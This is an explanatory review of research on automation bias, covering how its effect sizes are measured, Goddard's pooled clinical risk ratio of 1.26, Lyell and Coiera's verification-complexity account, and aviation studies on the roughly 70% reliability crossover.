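# Systematic reviews and meta-analyses of automation bias: how large the effect is and how consistent

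## What an effect size for automation bias measures

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking and reasoning for oneself. The aid may be a cockpit warning system, a program that interprets electrocardiograms, prescribing software that suggests a drug, or a chatbot that answers a doctor's question. Researchers call these systems decision aids, and a person makes the final decision. Decision aids often improve decisions on average, but automation bias concerns the cases where the aid is wrong and the person, who might have been right alone, ends up wrong too.

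The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) credits it to a 1999 paper by Skitka and colleagues, who tested students in a flight simulation. On some tasks, students with an unreliable aid made more errors than students with no aid, and they often followed its advice even though the experimenters had told them it could fail. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, repeats a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

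The shortcut leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is a wrong decision made by following incorrect advice, as when a doctor orders emergency treatment because the software labelled a normal electrocardiogram as a heart attack. An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the aid gave no prompt, as when a pharmacist lets a dangerous drug combination through because the software raised no alert.

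Researchers do not all define these categories the same way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reserves "commission error" for clinicians who follow wrong advice despite holding information that contradicts it. Goddard requires only that the person follow the wrong advice, which will usually give a higher count from the same data. Omission errors also overlap with complacency, in which operators monitor less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, so an estimate based on missed signals may partly reflect how busy people were. Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) offered one account of both. Goddard prefers to measure commission errors because they are the clearer case of automation bias.

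### Three comparisons

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, describe the bias in brief as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". Measuring over-reliance requires a reference point, and studies use three different ones, so automation bias has no single effect size.

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question without help, and 20 get it wrong. Of 100 similar people who receive correct advice, 10 get it wrong. Of another 100 who receive incorrect advice, 30 get it wrong. The people in this last group also wrote down an answer before they saw the advice, and 80 were right at that point. After the advice, 12 of those 80 switched to the wrong answer, and 2 of the 20 who had been wrong corrected themselves.

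| Comparison | Figures in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous advice against the unaided baseline | 30 wrong against 20 | Risk ratio 1.5; 10 percentage points |
| Erroneous advice against the correct-advice baseline | 30 wrong against 10 | Risk ratio 3.0; 20 percentage points |
| Negative consultations (right answers that become wrong after the advice) | 12 switches | 12% of all cases; 15% of cases first answered correctly |

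The risk ratio is the probability of a wrong decision in one condition divided by the probability in the comparison condition. A reader who saw "1.5" and "3.0" in two abstracts might conclude that one group was far more gullible than the other, even though both numbers describe the same behaviour.

Comparison with an unaided baseline comes closest to measuring harm in the ordinary sense, which is how many more mistakes people make with bad advice than with none. Goddard's pooled risk ratio of 1.26, from four medical studies, uses this baseline.

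The correct-advice baseline combines that harm with the loss of the help that correct advice gives. In the example, correct advice removes 10 errors and erroneous advice adds 10, so each accounts for half of the 20-point gap. If erroneous advice misled nobody, 20 people would be wrong with it, as many as without any aid, and the risk ratio against correct advice would still be 2.0. A study with only this baseline can therefore report a doubling of errors where no automation bias occurred. The comparison still shows how much a person's accuracy depends on the aid's accuracy, which a hospital may want to know before buying an aid.

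Some of the most striking numbers in the field compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These drops of about 60 and 37 points are very large, and the loss of a correct suggestion's help seems unlikely to explain most of them. But the figures alone don't show how the same readers would have done with no suggestion, so they don't show how much of each drop is harm from the wrong suggestion.

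Negative consultations are changes from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, so counting them requires each person's answer before and after. Goddard calls them the clearest measure of automation bias, because the obvious alternative, the share of erroneous advice that people follow, includes people who would have given the same wrong answer anyway. In the example, 30 people end up agreeing with the erroneous advice, but 18 of them had already chosen that answer, so only 12 switched to it. Another 2 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, which leaves the net increase of 10 wrong answers over the unaided baseline.

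One weakness of this measure is that some people change their minds on a second look whatever the aid tells them, and without a control group nobody can say how many. Goddard left negative consultations out of her meta-analysis because the studies that reported them had usually done so incidentally and without controlling for this effect. The design also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may make them more stubborn than they would be at work, where the advice is often on the screen from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 recent experiments on AI advice and found that 20 recorded a decision before the advice.

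Studies that count negative consultations can also differ in the denominator they use. Researchers may divide the switches by all cases or by the cases that people first answered correctly. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides them by all decisions on which the person and the aid initially disagreed. Suppose the 100 people who received erroneous advice answer a second yes/no question. Again 20 are wrong at first, but this time the aid is right and nobody switches from right to wrong. Together, the two questions give 200 cases, 160 correct first answers and 100 initial disagreements (80 on the first question and 20 on the second). The 12 switches on the first question are then 6% of all cases, 7.5% of correct first answers or 12% of initial disagreements.

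Adding the second question also halved the rate per case, from 12% to 6%, because people encountered fewer errors, although they were no less biased. A negative consultation rate over all cases thus depends on how often the aid is wrong, so comparing two such rates is not very meaningful without knowing the aids' accuracy.

Goddard's own experiment illustrates this. Twenty-six general practitioners each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios, 520 cases in all, and received correct advice in 70% of them. They switched from a right to a wrong prescription in 5.2% of all cases. Since only 50.4% of their first answers were right, these switches make up about 10% of the cases in which the first answer was right. If all the switches followed wrong advice, they make up about 17% of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

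### Risk ratios, percentage points and Hedges' g

After choosing the comparison, a reviewer still has to choose the unit. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.5 means that wrong decisions are 1.5 times as likely. How much that matters depends on the unaided error rate, because a ratio of 1.5 adds 2 percentage points to a rate of 4% but 20 points to a rate of 40%. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of health interventions, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) therefore advise against judging the importance of a risk ratio without the baseline risk.

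A risk ratio also cannot exceed 1 divided by the comparison group's risk, because no group can be wrong more than 100% of the time. If half of people get a difficult case wrong unaided, the ratio can be at most 2.0, even if everyone who receives erroneous advice follows it. If only 5% get an easy case wrong unaided, the ratio could reach 20. A modest risk ratio on a difficult task can therefore occur even when people rely heavily on the advice.

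The risk ratio also depends on whether researchers count wrong answers or right ones. In the example, erroneous advice raises wrong answers from 20 to 30, a risk ratio of 1.5, and lowers right answers from 80 to 70, a risk ratio of 0.875. The same result can therefore be reported as 50% more errors or 12.5% fewer correct answers. The change is 10 percentage points either way, though percentage points depend on the baseline in other respects.

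Many experiments do not produce a simple count of people who were right or wrong. They produce an average: a score over 20 trials, a reaction time, a rating. Meta-analysts who want to combine such outcomes often convert them to Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation, with a small-sample correction:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two means, and SD is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their own group's mean. The correction factor J is approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. With two groups of ten people, it shrinks the estimate by only about 4%.

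Hedges' g and the risk ratio cannot be compared directly because g depends on how much people differ from each other, and the risk ratio does not. Suppose participants answer 20 questions and average 4 errors unaided and 6 with erroneous advice. These are the 20% and 30% error rates of the earlier example, so the risk ratio is again 1.5. If the standard deviation is 2 errors, g is about 1.0, but if participants vary more and the standard deviation is 4, g is about 0.5. By a common convention, the first value is a large effect and the second a medium one, even though the erroneous advice added an average of 2 errors in both cases.

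Formulas can convert between the two families. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple one, which multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.5513 to get a standardized mean difference, the family of measures to which g belongs. The odds here are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The formula assumes that a continuous quantity with a bell-like (logistic) distribution lies behind the right and wrong answers, and that people vary equally in both conditions. For automation bias, these assumptions are more convenient than established.

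Converting a risk ratio also requires the baseline risk, which the ratio does not include. A risk ratio of 1.5 converts to about 0.30 when 20% of unaided people are wrong and to about 0.61 when 50% are. The choice of comparison also changes the result, which in the example is 0.30 against the unaided baseline and 0.74 against the correct-advice baseline.

### From single studies to a pooled estimate

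A systematic review is a search for all the studies on a question, with explicit rules for which to include and what to extract from each. The reviewers may then describe the studies, or count how many used a given measure or found a given result, as Raees and Papangelis do. They may also combine the studies' numbers statistically, which is called a meta-analysis. Deeks and colleagues note that a systematic review "need not contain any meta-analyses", and that an average can mislead when results vary widely or point in opposite directions. So "a systematic review found automation bias" may mean only that many of the included papers reported some. Goddard's review includes studies from several fields, but its pooled figure comes from only four of those studies.

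Deeks and colleagues also say that studies should be pooled only if their participants, interventions, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the average to be meaningful. They warn in particular about combining studies with different forms of control, which is a problem in automation bias research. Averaging the example's two risk ratios, 1.5 and 3.0, on the logarithmic scale that meta-analysts use for ratios gives 2.1, which does not estimate the effect in either comparison.

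Where pooling does make sense, the analyst first computes the same effect measure for every study, along with its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result. The analyst then takes a weighted average. A fixed-effect meta-analysis is usually read as assuming that all studies estimate the same effect. It weights each study by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so large, precise studies have the most influence on the average.

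A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, usually with a normal distribution around a mean. This is more believable than a single identical effect when one study tests nurses with drug orders and another tests students in a flight simulator. The variance of the true effects is called tau-squared. The analyst adds it to each study's error variance, so each study's weight is 1/(SE² + tau-squared).

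Adding tau-squared to each study's error variance evens out the weights. If two studies have error variances of 0.01 and 0.09, the larger study gets 90% of the weight under a fixed-effect model, but 72% when tau-squared is 0.04. The smaller study gets more weight because it gives information about another of the many true effects, which a single study cannot do, however precise it is. Small studies therefore have more influence on the result, which is a problem if the ones that get published are those with striking results. Tests for publication bias try to detect this.

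Such an analysis produces five numbers, and another hypothetical example helps show how they differ. In it, ten studies compare erroneous advice with the unaided baseline. Their pooled risk ratio is 1.5, each study has an error variance of 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, and tau-squared is 0.09.

The pooled mean of 1.5 estimates the average true effect across settings, so the true effect in any particular hospital or cockpit may be larger or smaller.

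The 95% confidence interval, 1.23 to 1.82, shows only the uncertainty about the average effect. Deeks and colleagues warn that readers commonly mistake it for the spread of effects across studies. With enough studies, the interval can become very narrow even when the effects themselves differ widely.

Tau-squared describes the spread of effects, or heterogeneity, but in units few people can picture. Its square root, here 0.3, is the standard deviation of the true effects on the logarithmic scale.

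I-squared is the share of the observed variation between studies that reflects true differences and not chance. Here it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%. It is probably the most misread of the five statistics, because it looks like a measure of how much the effect varies. Suppose the ten studies had been much smaller, each with an error variance of 0.09. The true effects would be just as scattered, but I-squared would be 50%, because chance would account for more of the observed variation. A low I-squared may therefore reflect either consistent effects or imprecise studies.

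The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to fall. A simple version is

M ± t × √(tau-squared + SE²)

where M is the pooled mean, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are studies, about 2.26 for ten. After conversion back from logarithms the interval runs from 0.73 to 3.07. With the smaller studies it would be 0.71 to 3.15, hardly different, even though I-squared fell from 90% to 50%.

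The prediction interval is the most useful of the five for someone about to install a decision aid. The confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.82 is firm evidence that erroneous advice makes people worse on average, but the prediction interval allows for a new setting in which erroneous advice triples the errors and another in which it does no harm. Al Amer and Lin (2021) likewise note, in *Empirical assessment of prediction intervals in Cochrane meta-analyses*, that the confidence interval for a medical treatment may not reflect the effect that a future study will find. Ignoring heterogeneity altogether is worse, since it makes even the confidence interval too narrow. It is also common; according to *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, 26 of 31 medical reviews that had not used a random-effects model showed signs of moderate or large heterogeneity.

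All of this depends on a reasonably accurate estimate of tau-squared, which a handful of studies cannot supply. Deeks and colleagues suggest using prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more, and warn that with few studies the interval can be misleadingly wide or narrow. The standard test for heterogeneity also has little power with few studies, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the effect is constant. Goddard's four studies gave a tau-squared of zero and an I-squared of 0%, which is compatible with a uniform effect but also with substantial variation that the analysis had little chance of detecting.

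## Systematic reviews of clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians about an individual patient, for example by proposing a diagnosis, interpreting an electrocardiogram (ECG) or warning about a drug. Later papers take much of what they say about automation bias in this setting from two systematic reviews. Goddard and colleagues (online 2011, print 2012) calculated the pooled risk ratio of 1.26. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, challenged the usual account of when people stop checking, but did not pool results.

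### The search and the 74 studies

Between September 2009 and January 2010, Goddard and colleagues searched the databases MEDLINE/PubMed, CINAHL, PsycInfo, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science. They combined terms for automation or decision support with terms for human factors and errors, or with "automation bias" and near-synonyms such as "complacency". They set no limit on publication date but took only papers in English, and they restricted the PubMed results to randomized trials and comparative studies.

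Clinical evidence was scarce, so the reviewers set broad inclusion rules. A study in any field, with novices or experts, qualified if it observed people using an automated aid and measured how appropriately they used it. The measure could be agreement with the aid, a change in accuracy after advice, a comparison with unaided people, or the types of error people made. The reviewers excluded papers about the technology alone, studies of group decisions, and studies that reported only final outcomes such as patients' health, which do not show whether the doctor followed the software.

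The search returned 13,821 references. Screening titles and abstracts left 467. The reviewers read 119 papers in full and kept 64. Citation searching added nine more and personal correspondence added one, for a total of 74. A shorter paper, *Decision support and automation bias* (2011), gives preliminary results of what appears to be the same review, so the two are probably not independent.

About 30 of the 74 studies came from health care and slightly fewer from aviation. The other 16 came from general human–computer interaction research, the military and elsewhere. Nearly half of the health care studies tested computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a medical image.

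Even these image-reading studies disagreed. In four of them, inaccurate software lowered both sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities that readers find) and specificity (the share of normal images that they correctly clear). In four others, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Some studies found no automation bias, although their design could have detected it. Moberg, who ran one of these in 2001, explained that the software's false alarms mostly fell on different spots from the ones that mislead human readers, so readers could easily dismiss them. If that is right, the harm from an aid depends on how plausible its errors are as well as how many it makes.

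### The four pooled studies

Goddard and colleagues pooled only four studies, choosing those with the highest quality scores and the most similar methods. All four were clinical, used text-based output that did not interrupt the user, and had a comparison group without the computer's output. The reviewers described the result as small and indicative.

Three of the four studies concern ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. Hillson (1995) gave participants ten written cases with ECGs and asked for their diagnostic impressions; half the participants also received a computer report. Tsai (2003) had 30 physicians interpret ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation.

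The third ECG study, Southern's *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), tested 105 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, on a single ECG. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a false computer report of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others included no report.

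In Sowan's (2006) simulation of drug infusions for children, nurses tried to detect medication errors while working from either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

| Study | Wrong with the computer's output | Wrong without it | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) | 43.4% |
| Tsai (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) | 34.0% |
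| Sowan (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) | 12.8% |
| Southern (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) | 9.8% |
| Pooled | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | 100% |

All four studies found an effect in the same direction, although two of them, taken individually, are also consistent with no effect. I-squared was 0% (P = 0.68 for heterogeneity), but the test has little power with four studies, and the reviewers had chosen them partly for their similarity. The reviewers also describe the four as studies in which erroneous advice reduced accuracy, so it is unclear whether they would have pooled a similar study that found no reduction. Four studies are too few to test for publication bias, and the prediction interval is wider than the confidence interval in the table.

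The denominators in Southern's row add up to 210, twice the number of residents, so the reviewers apparently counted two outcomes for each person. One was recommending urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, which 17 of 56 residents did with the false report and 5 of 49 did without it. Subtracting these counts from the row's totals leaves 28 of 56 and 20 of 49, which seem to be the residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia.

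The false report did not significantly change how residents read the ECG (P = 0.62), but it raised the share who recommended revascularization from 10% to 30%. Among residents who read the ECG as ischaemia, 54% recommended the procedure with the false report and 25% without it. Perhaps the computer's agreement made them confident enough to act on a reading they would have reached anyway. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* concludes that studies of interpretations alone will underestimate the harm. The Hillson and Tsai studies, which together carry 77% of the weight, measured interpretations.

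Sowan's study also fits poorly, because a handwritten order is not quite the same as having no aid, and failing to notice an infusion error is not clearly the same as following bad advice. Neither problem changes the average much. It is about 1.23 with only the ECG readings from Southern's study, and about 1.27 with only the revascularization decisions. Leaving out Sowan's study keeps it at 1.26.

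The precision of the average is less certain than the average itself. The 360 decisions in Tsai's study came from 30 physicians, and decisions by the same person tend to be similar. A calculation that treats them as independent will usually produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

The true increase in wrong decisions may also be somewhat smaller than 26% because of how errors were counted. Hillson and Tsai counted wrong answers that matched the computer's wrong answer, which unaided participants could give only by making the same mistake themselves. A doctor who would have misdiagnosed the patient anyway, but switches to the computer's misdiagnosis after seeing the report, adds one to the count without adding a wrong decision.

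### From a 26% increase to a number of errors

The risk ratio applies only to cases in which the advice is wrong, and it multiplies the error rate people would have without help. If 20% of clinicians would get a case wrong unaided, wrong advice raises that to 25.2%, and an unaided error rate of 5% rises to 6.3%.

| Wrong unaided | Wrong with erroneous advice | Extra errors per 100 cases with erroneous advice (95% CI) |
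|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 1.3 (0.6–2.2) |
| 20% | 25.2% | 5.2 (2.2–8.8) |
| 42% (the pooled studies) | 53% | 11 (5–18) |

The first row is the least trustworthy. Unaided error rates in the four pooled studies ran from 26% to 70%, so the studies don't show what happens on a task that 95% of clinicians get right, where the risk ratio could easily be larger. In Hillson's study, the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.43, because 70% of the unaided participants were already wrong.

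The extrapolation depends on whether one assumes a constant ratio for wrong answers or for right answers. In the pooled data, 46% of answers were right with erroneous output and 58% without it, a ratio of about 0.79. Applying that ratio to a task with 95% right answers leaves about 75% right, or 25% wrong, whereas a constant ratio for wrong answers gives an error rate of 6.3%. Clinicians are presumably harder to mislead on easy cases, which argues against the higher figure, but the four studies cannot settle the question. For the task with 20% unaided errors, the gap is smaller, 25% against about 36%.

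The harm across all of a clinic's cases also depends on how often the aid is wrong. If it errs in one case in ten and clinicians would get 20% of those cases wrong unaided, a risk ratio of 1.26 means about 5 extra errors per 1,000 cases. These must be weighed against the errors that correct advice prevents, and most studies in the review found that people did better overall with an aid. Goddard and colleagues found that studies rarely reported the aid's accuracy, so readers usually cannot make this calculation for the systems tested.

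The 26% is the relative increase in wrong answers, not the share of clinicians who follow erroneous advice. In the pooled studies, people gave the wrong answer in 54% of cases when they had the erroneous output and in 42% of cases without it. The difference of 12 percentage points, rather than the 54%, comes closest to the share of cases in which the erroneous output led to a wrong answer.

Some later papers also credit the figure to the wrong review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to Lyell and Coiera, but describes a meta-analysis covering ECG interpretation and drug administration, which fits Goddard's four studies. A reader who finds the figure under both names may think it comes from two independent reviews.

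### Negative consultations

Four other studies in Goddard's review counted negative consultations, or switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Like the pooled studies, all four used text-based systems that did not interrupt the user. Across the four studies, negative consultations occurred in 6% to 11% of all cases.

The 6% comes from Friedman (1999), who studied general diagnostic software. After consulting it, users gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%, for a net gain of 6 percentage points. Berner (2003) found 21 negative consultations in 272 cases, or 8%. McKibbon (2006) found a rate of 11% among physicians who answered simulated clinical questions using electronic information resources they chose themselves. These resources did not give a single recommendation to follow, so some physicians may have found sound information and misapplied it.

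Westbrook (2005) reported that clinicians changed 7% of their answers from right to wrong after using the system. They had answered only 29% of questions correctly beforehand, so they lost about a quarter of their right answers. Afterwards they answered 50% correctly, so they must also have changed about 28% from wrong to right, or four corrections for each new error. In Friedman's study the ratio was two to one.

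Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. About 7% of the 560 pairs of estimates were negative consultations, which the researchers say is in line with the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review.

The agreement is less informative than it looks, because the aids' error rates and people's initial accuracy probably differed between studies. Rosbach's participants also estimated a continuous quantity, so the researchers had to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct. A stricter cut-off would leave fewer correct first estimates to overturn. Without a group that repeated the task unaided, we cannot tell how many estimates would have changed over two weeks anyway.

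### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Goddard and colleagues also looked for factors that influence automation bias. For this they compared the conclusions of individual studies without pooling the results, so their findings suggest the direction of each factor's effect but not its size.

Eight papers gave evidence on experience, more than on any other factor. Less experienced users tended to accept incorrect advice more often, but they could also benefit most from a good aid. In one study, physicians followed the software more readily when they had less confidence in their own diagnosis. Familiarity with the aid itself may increase automation bias, since one experiment found that people monitored a system less carefully as they got used to it.

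The review found less evidence on remedies. Berner found that people were more likely to switch to incorrect advice when the screen displayed it prominently. McGuirl (2006) found that users relied on an aid more appropriately when it updated its stated confidence with each piece of advice. Two studies found that making people accountable for their decisions reduced the bias. A third found that imposing accountability had no effect, although participants who felt accountable made fewer errors. A hospital could reasonably try any of these measures, but the review does not show how many errors each would prevent.

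### Multitasking and the effort of checking

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and systems, could not easily explain why a doctor with nothing else to do would accept a wrong ECG report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency to competing demands on attention. For example, an operator who steers by hand while a computer monitors the engine can free attention for steering by checking the engine gauges less often, which does no harm as long as the computer is right. An operator who did not have to steer would have attention to spare and should catch the computer's failures. By the time of Lyell and Coiera's review, the prevailing view in the field was that automation bias, too, occurred only when people were multitasking.

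The two researchers compared this literature with the clinical one. They searched nine databases for papers from 1983 to 2015, identified 890 and included 40, only 6 of them from health care. A study qualified if automation assisted a task and errors resulted. Participants also had to be able to check the automation and do the task manually, because someone who cannot check an answer has little choice but to trust it. The researchers grouped the tasks, noted whether each study involved multitasking, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output.

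They also found automation bias in single tasks. The output in these tasks was hard to verify, and the tasks typically involved diagnosis, whereas the human factors literature had concentrated on monitoring. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, explain that "verification complexity" refers to the number of steps a person needs to check the output. A step can be acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using information. To check an alarm about low oil pressure, an operator may only need to read a gauge and compare it with a limit. To check a report of ischaemia, a doctor has to examine several traces, judge whether their shape is abnormal, consider harmless explanations and relate the result to the patient's symptoms.

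Lyell and Coiera proposed that cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, connects the two literatures. Multitasking uses up attention by adding other work, but a single diagnosis can also use it up if the advice is laborious to check. In both situations, people save effort by accepting the advice. Checking a diagnosis properly can take about as much work as making it from scratch, which removes much of the reason for having an aid.

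The review contains no pooled effect size, so its whole argument rests on sorting and counting studies. A few sound single-task studies that find automation bias are still enough to refute the older view that it occurs only under multitasking, whatever the size of the effect. Hillson's and Southern's ECG experiments, which had unaided comparison groups, are good examples.

The claim that verification complexity explains the bias requires evidence that the effect grows as checking gets harder. The diagnostic and monitoring studies differed in ways other than the effort of checking, probably including their participants' training. Since the reviewers included only studies in which errors resulted, they could learn little from complex tasks that people performed with the aid without error. They also reported that few studies had tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a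 control condition, and that studies differed widely in how they reported it.

Direct tests have given mixed support to the idea that more demanding conditions increase automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias errors. An experiment by Xu (2007), included in Goddard's review, found better performance on harder trials, perhaps because participants inspected the data more closely. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists make half of their estimates under time pressure. Negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgment, were no more frequent in that half, but the resulting errors were larger, and participants relied more on the AI.

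One possible reason for the mixed results is that the number of steps in a task does not show whether a person will take them. Hondrich and Ruschemeier therefore consider the user's inclination to verify and circumstances such as time limits, as well as the task itself. They suggest that the weakest of these three factors determines how much checking happens, so an easily checked output would not help a clinician who has no time to look. They base this argument on the literature and did not test it. They also report that interventions to reduce cognitive load were the most effective in Lyell and Coiera's review, but Lyell and Coiera themselves conclude only that strategies to minimize the bias "might focus on cognitive load reduction".

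### Whether anyone has updated the estimate

No later review appears to have replaced the clinical estimate of 1.26. Lyell and Coiera's search extended five years past Goddard's, but they did not attempt a new estimate. In 2026, Rosbach and colleagues still gave 26% as the meta-analytic figure for clinical decision support. The recent review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues rather than a pooled figure.

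The number that people still cite therefore comes from studies published between 1995 and 2009, three of them about ECG software. More data for an update may already exist. Goddard and colleagues noted that automation bias was usually incidental to a study's main purpose, and that researchers often had the relevant cases in their raw data but rarely analysed them separately.

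## Quantitative syntheses from aviation and process control research

Human factors researchers have tested imperfect automation for decades, mostly in simulated cockpits, air traffic control centres and industrial control rooms. Two quantitative syntheses cover this work, but neither gives a figure comparable to the clinical risk ratio of 1.26. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how accurate an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) examined what happens to performance as machines take over more of a task. Automation bias is one of several factors that contribute to both results.

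### The 70% crossover

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon collected experiments on aids that detect or diagnose something, such as alarms. For each aid, they compared people's performance with and without it, and related the difference to the aid's reliability (the share of its outputs that are correct). Their linear regression line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, meaning that people tended to do better with an aid than without it above that level, and worse below it.

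The abstract reports 20 studies. In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) count 16 that met the inclusion rules. The rules required an unaided baseline, at least one imperfect aid, and enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. Participants also had to see all the raw information the aid used and know from training or instructions that the aid could be wrong.

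The last rule matters for automation bias because it excludes people who have come to trust an aid that has never failed them, and these people may be the most likely to miss its first error.

Rein and colleagues called the 2007 synthesis an informal meta-analysis and ran a more rigorous version with 12 studies. They put the crossover at 65%, close to the original figure, but with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. That interval is wide enough that an aid that is right half the time might help people or harm them.

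The interval is so wide partly because a crossover is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If the fitted line is

benefit = a + b × reliability

then the benefit is zero where reliability equals −a/b. When the line is shallow, a small error in its height moves the crossing point a long way. Suppose that each 10 points of reliability add 0.2 standard deviations of benefit. If the line is too high by 0.2, the estimated crossover is 10 points too low. With half the slope, the same error moves it by 20 points.

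Reliability also depends on which cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues examined whether Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close, was accurate enough to display on the radar controller's screen. Its reliability was above the upper limit of their interval when they counted many of the aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the lower limit when they counted none of them.

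In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are on course for a conflict. A warning program detects 30 of these, misses 10, raises 60 false alarms and correctly gives no alert for the other 900 pairs. Its reliability is 93% if all pairs count, but 30% if those 900 are excluded. A program that never raised an alert would score 96% on the first measure. A controller might care more about the share of alerts that are genuine, which is 33% here. Rein and colleagues also tested that measure, the aid's hit rate and its false alarm rate, and found no statistically reliable relationship between any of them and the benefit of the aid.

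The 70% crossover is also an average over the tasks that researchers happened to study, and there is no good reason to expect it in every task. Someone who always followed the aid would be right as often as the aid, so the aid would help whenever it was more accurate than that person alone. For a pilot who is right 95% of the time unaided, the crossover would then be 95%. The general practitioners in Goddard's prescribing experiment were right in about half of their first answers, so an aid that was right 70% of the time would have improved their results even if they had followed it blindly.

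### What the crossover implies about wrong advice

People who ignored a poor aid would do about as well as they do without one, so performance below that baseline suggests that they keep using it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how people may continue to depend on an aid with a reliability below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is highly reliable, people depend on it too little. They do better than they would alone, but less well than if they had depended on the aid completely. Later research on human–AI synergy addresses the same shortfall.

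Under strong assumptions, one can get from the crossover to the harm of wrong advice. Let B be the number of percentage points that correct advice adds to people's accuracy, and H the number that wrong advice takes away, both compared with no advice. If r is the aid's reliability, then

net benefit = r × B − (1 − r) × H

which is zero when r = H/(B + H). A crossover of 70% means that one piece of wrong advice does about 2.3 times as much harm as one piece of correct advice does good. At the ends of the interval that Rein and colleagues found, the ratio would be 0.6 and 2.6, so even the claim that wrong advice does more harm than correct advice does good is uncertain.

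The crossover also doesn't measure the absolute size of the harm. It would be 70% if correct advice added 3 points and wrong advice removed 7, and also if the figures were 30 and 70, but automation bias would be ten times as large in the second case.

The formula treats B and H as constant whatever the aid's reliability, but they probably vary with it. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) with a simulated chemical plant, participants who could not check an alarm mostly followed nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all of them. They ignored nearly all alarms only when half or fewer were genuine. People who ignore an aid are not misled by its wrong advice, but they also lose the benefit of its correct advice, so genuine alarms go unanswered. These all-or-nothing strategies became much less common when participants could check the alarms against other information.

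An aid can also make performance worse without misleading anyone. A controller who checks every false alarm and correctly dismisses it still loses time and may neglect another aircraft. This would lower an overall performance score, even though the controller followed no wrong advice. This kind of loss is more likely when people do two tasks at once, as they did in many of the experiments.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

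*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, by Onnasch and colleagues, examines whether people cope worse with a machine's failure when the machine had been doing more of the work. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

They ordered the systems using a model with four stages. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, these stages might be an alert about an abnormal symptom, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug. Each stage also has levels. A machine that acts unless a person vetoes it is at a higher level than one that offers a list of options. A system has a higher degree of automation if it works at a later stage, at a higher level, or at more stages. The researchers could not rank two systems if one had a higher level but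 worked at an earlier stage, but none of the studies compared such systems.

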